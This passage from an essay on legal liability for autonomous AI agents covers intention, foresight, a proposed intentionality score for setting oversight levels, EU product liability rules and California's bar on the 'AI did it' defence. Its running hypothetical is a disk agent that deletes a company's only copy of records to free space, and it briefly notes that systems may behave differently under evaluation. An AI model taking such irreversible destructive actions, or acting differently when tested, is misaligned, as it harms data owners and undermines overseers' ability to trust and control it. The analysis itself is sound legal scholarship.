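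If the disk agent's developer rewarded it for free space and gave the data no weight, that would suggest carelessness about the data, but not a wish to destroy them. A reward that rose whenever compliance records disappeared would be strong evidence of purpose. A formal definition of intention, such as Ward and colleagues', is useful here, especially for fraud or manipulation, where liability often depends on what someone was trying to achieve.

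But an agent's aims don't always show what its makers intended. Training can produce an aim that nobody chose, as with the CoinRun agent, and a programmer with a guilty purpose can give an agent an innocent goal. When the reward function and the agent's behaviour suggest different aims, a court needs to know whether the developers had noticed the mismatch.

Mukherjee and Chang's treatment of foresight is useful but too broad. If a system logged "no backup exists" during testing and the developer ignored the warning, the developer can hardly claim the loss was unforeseeable. A log written seconds before the deletion is different, because the developer could not have read it before releasing the agent. Mukherjee and Chang would also treat developers as if they knew the risks described in the training data. A large language model's training data describe almost every known risk, so this rule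 would make nearly any harm foreseeable.

### A score for intentional behaviour

Both approaches usually apply after something has gone wrong. Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose measuring a system beforehand and adjusting human oversight to the result. Their Functional Intentionality Test scores five traits from 0 to 4:

- purpose, or keeping to a stable objective
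- foresight, or anticipating consequences
- volition, or starting actions that the prompt did not request
- temporal commitment, or continuing over time and after interruptions
- coherence, or choosing steps that fit the goal

The overall score is the plain average, (P + F + V + T + C)/5, which places the system in one of five bands.

| Average score | Intentionality level |
|---|---|
| Below 1.0 | 0 |
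| 1.0 to below 2.0 | 1 |
| 2.0 to below 3.0 | 2 |
| 3.0 to below 3.6 | 3 |
| 3.6 and above | 4 |

Chiappetta and Mahari consider ordinary monitoring sufficient at low levels. At moderate levels, they call for approval checkpoints, restricted tools and structured logs. At high levels, they call for compulsory human approval of high-impact actions, isolated test environments and continuous evaluation. In their example, a hypothetical assistant that drafts and revises contracts scores about 3.0, so a lawyer should approve its key clauses.

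Suppose the disk agent scores 4 for purpose, 1 for foresight and 3 for each of the other traits. Its average is 2.8, which is level 2. If the developer trains it to anticipate the effects of deletion and its foresight rises to 4, its average becomes 3.4, which is level 3. It now needs more supervision, although it may be less likely to destroy an only copy. Chiappetta and Mahari also suggest reducing a system's foresight by limiting how far it plans, which could make this agent more dangerous.

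The average also doesn't measure what an agent aims at, so an agent that wants space and one that wants to destroy evidence could have the same score. For manipulation or fraud, an investigator would have to identify a particular intended outcome, as BDI logics and causal definitions of intention do. The test is better suited to deciding in advance which systems need approval steps and detailed logs.

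Chiappetta and Mahari call the test a measurement proposal and say that nobody has validated it. The cut-offs are provisional, the reliability of human scorers is unknown, and a system might behave differently during evaluation than in use. A company could not yet rely on a level 2 score as proof that its supervision was adequate.

### Europe's rules on defective products

Some current liability law does not depend on anyone's state of mind. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable without fault for damage caused by defective products, and expressly includes software. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Member states must write it into national law, but *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that on 4 December Austria's government had still not put a bill before parliament.

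A claimant has to prove that the product was defective, that damage occurred and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The claimant does not have to prove what the agent knew or intended, or that the developer was careless.

Causal responsibility is therefore the most useful formal notion here, but deliberative STIT defines it too strictly. At (delete, skip), the agent did not guarantee the loss, but its decision to delete was a but-for cause. If the agent was defective because it deleted folders without checking for a backup, its manufacturer cannot reduce its liability by pointing to another company's backup program. The backup program may be defective too, since the directive takes into account any failure of a product whose purpose is to prevent damage. The two manufacturers can then be jointly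 and severally liable, so the victim can claim the full amount from either. Mu and Najib's shares of responsibility would matter only afterwards, when one manufacturer seeks a contribution from the other.

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) addresses Matthias's problem directly. According to its recitals, which explain the directive's aims, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this behaviour causes. However, manufacturers are exempt if they prove that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect while the product was under their control. This exemption depends on the knowledge available in the field, so a developer cannot use its own ignorance as a defence.

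Proof is also easier when a system is hard to understand. If a manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence after a court order, the court must presume that the product was defective. If proof remains excessively difficult for technical reasons, the court must presume a defect, or its causal link to the damage, once the claimant shows that it is likely. The manufacturer can rebut either presumption. In a case about an AI system, the claimant does not have to explain how the system's characteristics make causation hard to prove.

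The company in the disk example still could not claim under the directive, because only natural persons can receive compensation and the directive excludes data used for professional purposes, even if someone also uses them privately. A person whose home computer runs a commercial disk agent could claim for deleted family photographs. If a backup lets the owner restore them at no cost, as at (delete, copy), there may be no material loss to compensate.

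Purely financial losses do not trigger liability either. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts the directive with JPMorgan's policy of leaving customers to bear losses caused by an AI agent, and notes that customers could not recover such losses under the new rules. Other claims, such as breach of contract or negligence, remain available under national law. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that European lawmakers were divided in October 2026 over whether to bring back separate liability rules for AI.

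### California's bar on blaming the AI

Under a narrower California rule, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Assembly Bill 316 added the rule to the state's *Civil Code* as section 1714.46, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

In variant A, a company might cite the formula [a]φ to argue that the agent alone saw to the loss. The statute bars that defence but does not make the company automatically liable. Defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. A company could argue that the disk would have failed anyway, or that nobody could have anticipated the deletion. The plaintiff still needs a ground for the claim, such as the general duty of ordinary care in managing one's property, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee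 listed as existing law when it analysed the bill.

Strict product liability is less certain in the United States than in Europe, because American courts have often treated software as information rather than as a product. In 2025 a federal court in Florida let a product liability claim against the chatbot company Character Technologies proceed, distinguishing the chatbot's design from the content of its messages. Mukherjee and Chang doubt that this reasoning will extend to purely functional agents, which lack the chatbot's humanlike design, so their doubt applies to a disk agent.

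### What to ask the developer, deployer and user

People also disagree about who in the chain from model provider to user should be responsible. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (Burgess, 2026) defends a "downstream principle", under which whoever accepts an output and acts on it is responsible for doing so. On this view, the model's provider answers for responding to the prompt, and the company that built the agent around the model answers for turning the response into a command. The agent's owner has ultimate responsibility for the agent, and the user has final responsibility for choosing to use the whole chain. Burgess adds that users who accept a tool's terms take on the risk of using it.

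The European directive instead places liability mainly on manufacturers, who cannot exclude it by contract. That seems fairer to a home user who cannot inspect the agent. Burgess's principle is more convincing for a company that read the warnings, chose the permissions and could have required approval before each deletion.

Whichever view one takes, a complete formal verdict on the disk agent leaves these questions open:

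- **Developer:** Did it know from testing that the agent sometimes deletes only copies? Did the reward give any weight to keeping data? Could it have made the agent search for a duplicate at little cost, and did it warn customers that the agent does not?
- **Deployer:** Who gave the agent permission to delete client records, and did it also have permission to archive them? Who was responsible for the backup service? Did anyone review the logs or have the power to stop a deletion?
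- **User:** Did the manager ask for "more space" or name the folder? Did the manager know that it was the only copy, or want the records gone? Did the agent display a warning that the manager dismissed?

The answers can change who answers for the harm even when every formula about the agent stays the same. If the manager named the folder in order to destroy evidence, the manager acted purposely, even if the agent aimed only to free space. If the deployer had switched off the backup service without telling anyone, most of the fault may lie with the deployer.

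Sometimes the relevant knowledge is spread across a company. One employee may know that the backup service is off, and another that the agent will delete old folders that night, but neither knows that data will be lost. American courts have sometimes added employees' knowledge together and attributed the total to the corporation, so the company could count as knowing what no single employee knew. To represent this, a modeller would need a knowledge operator for the company as a group and a list of the employees whose knowledge it includes.
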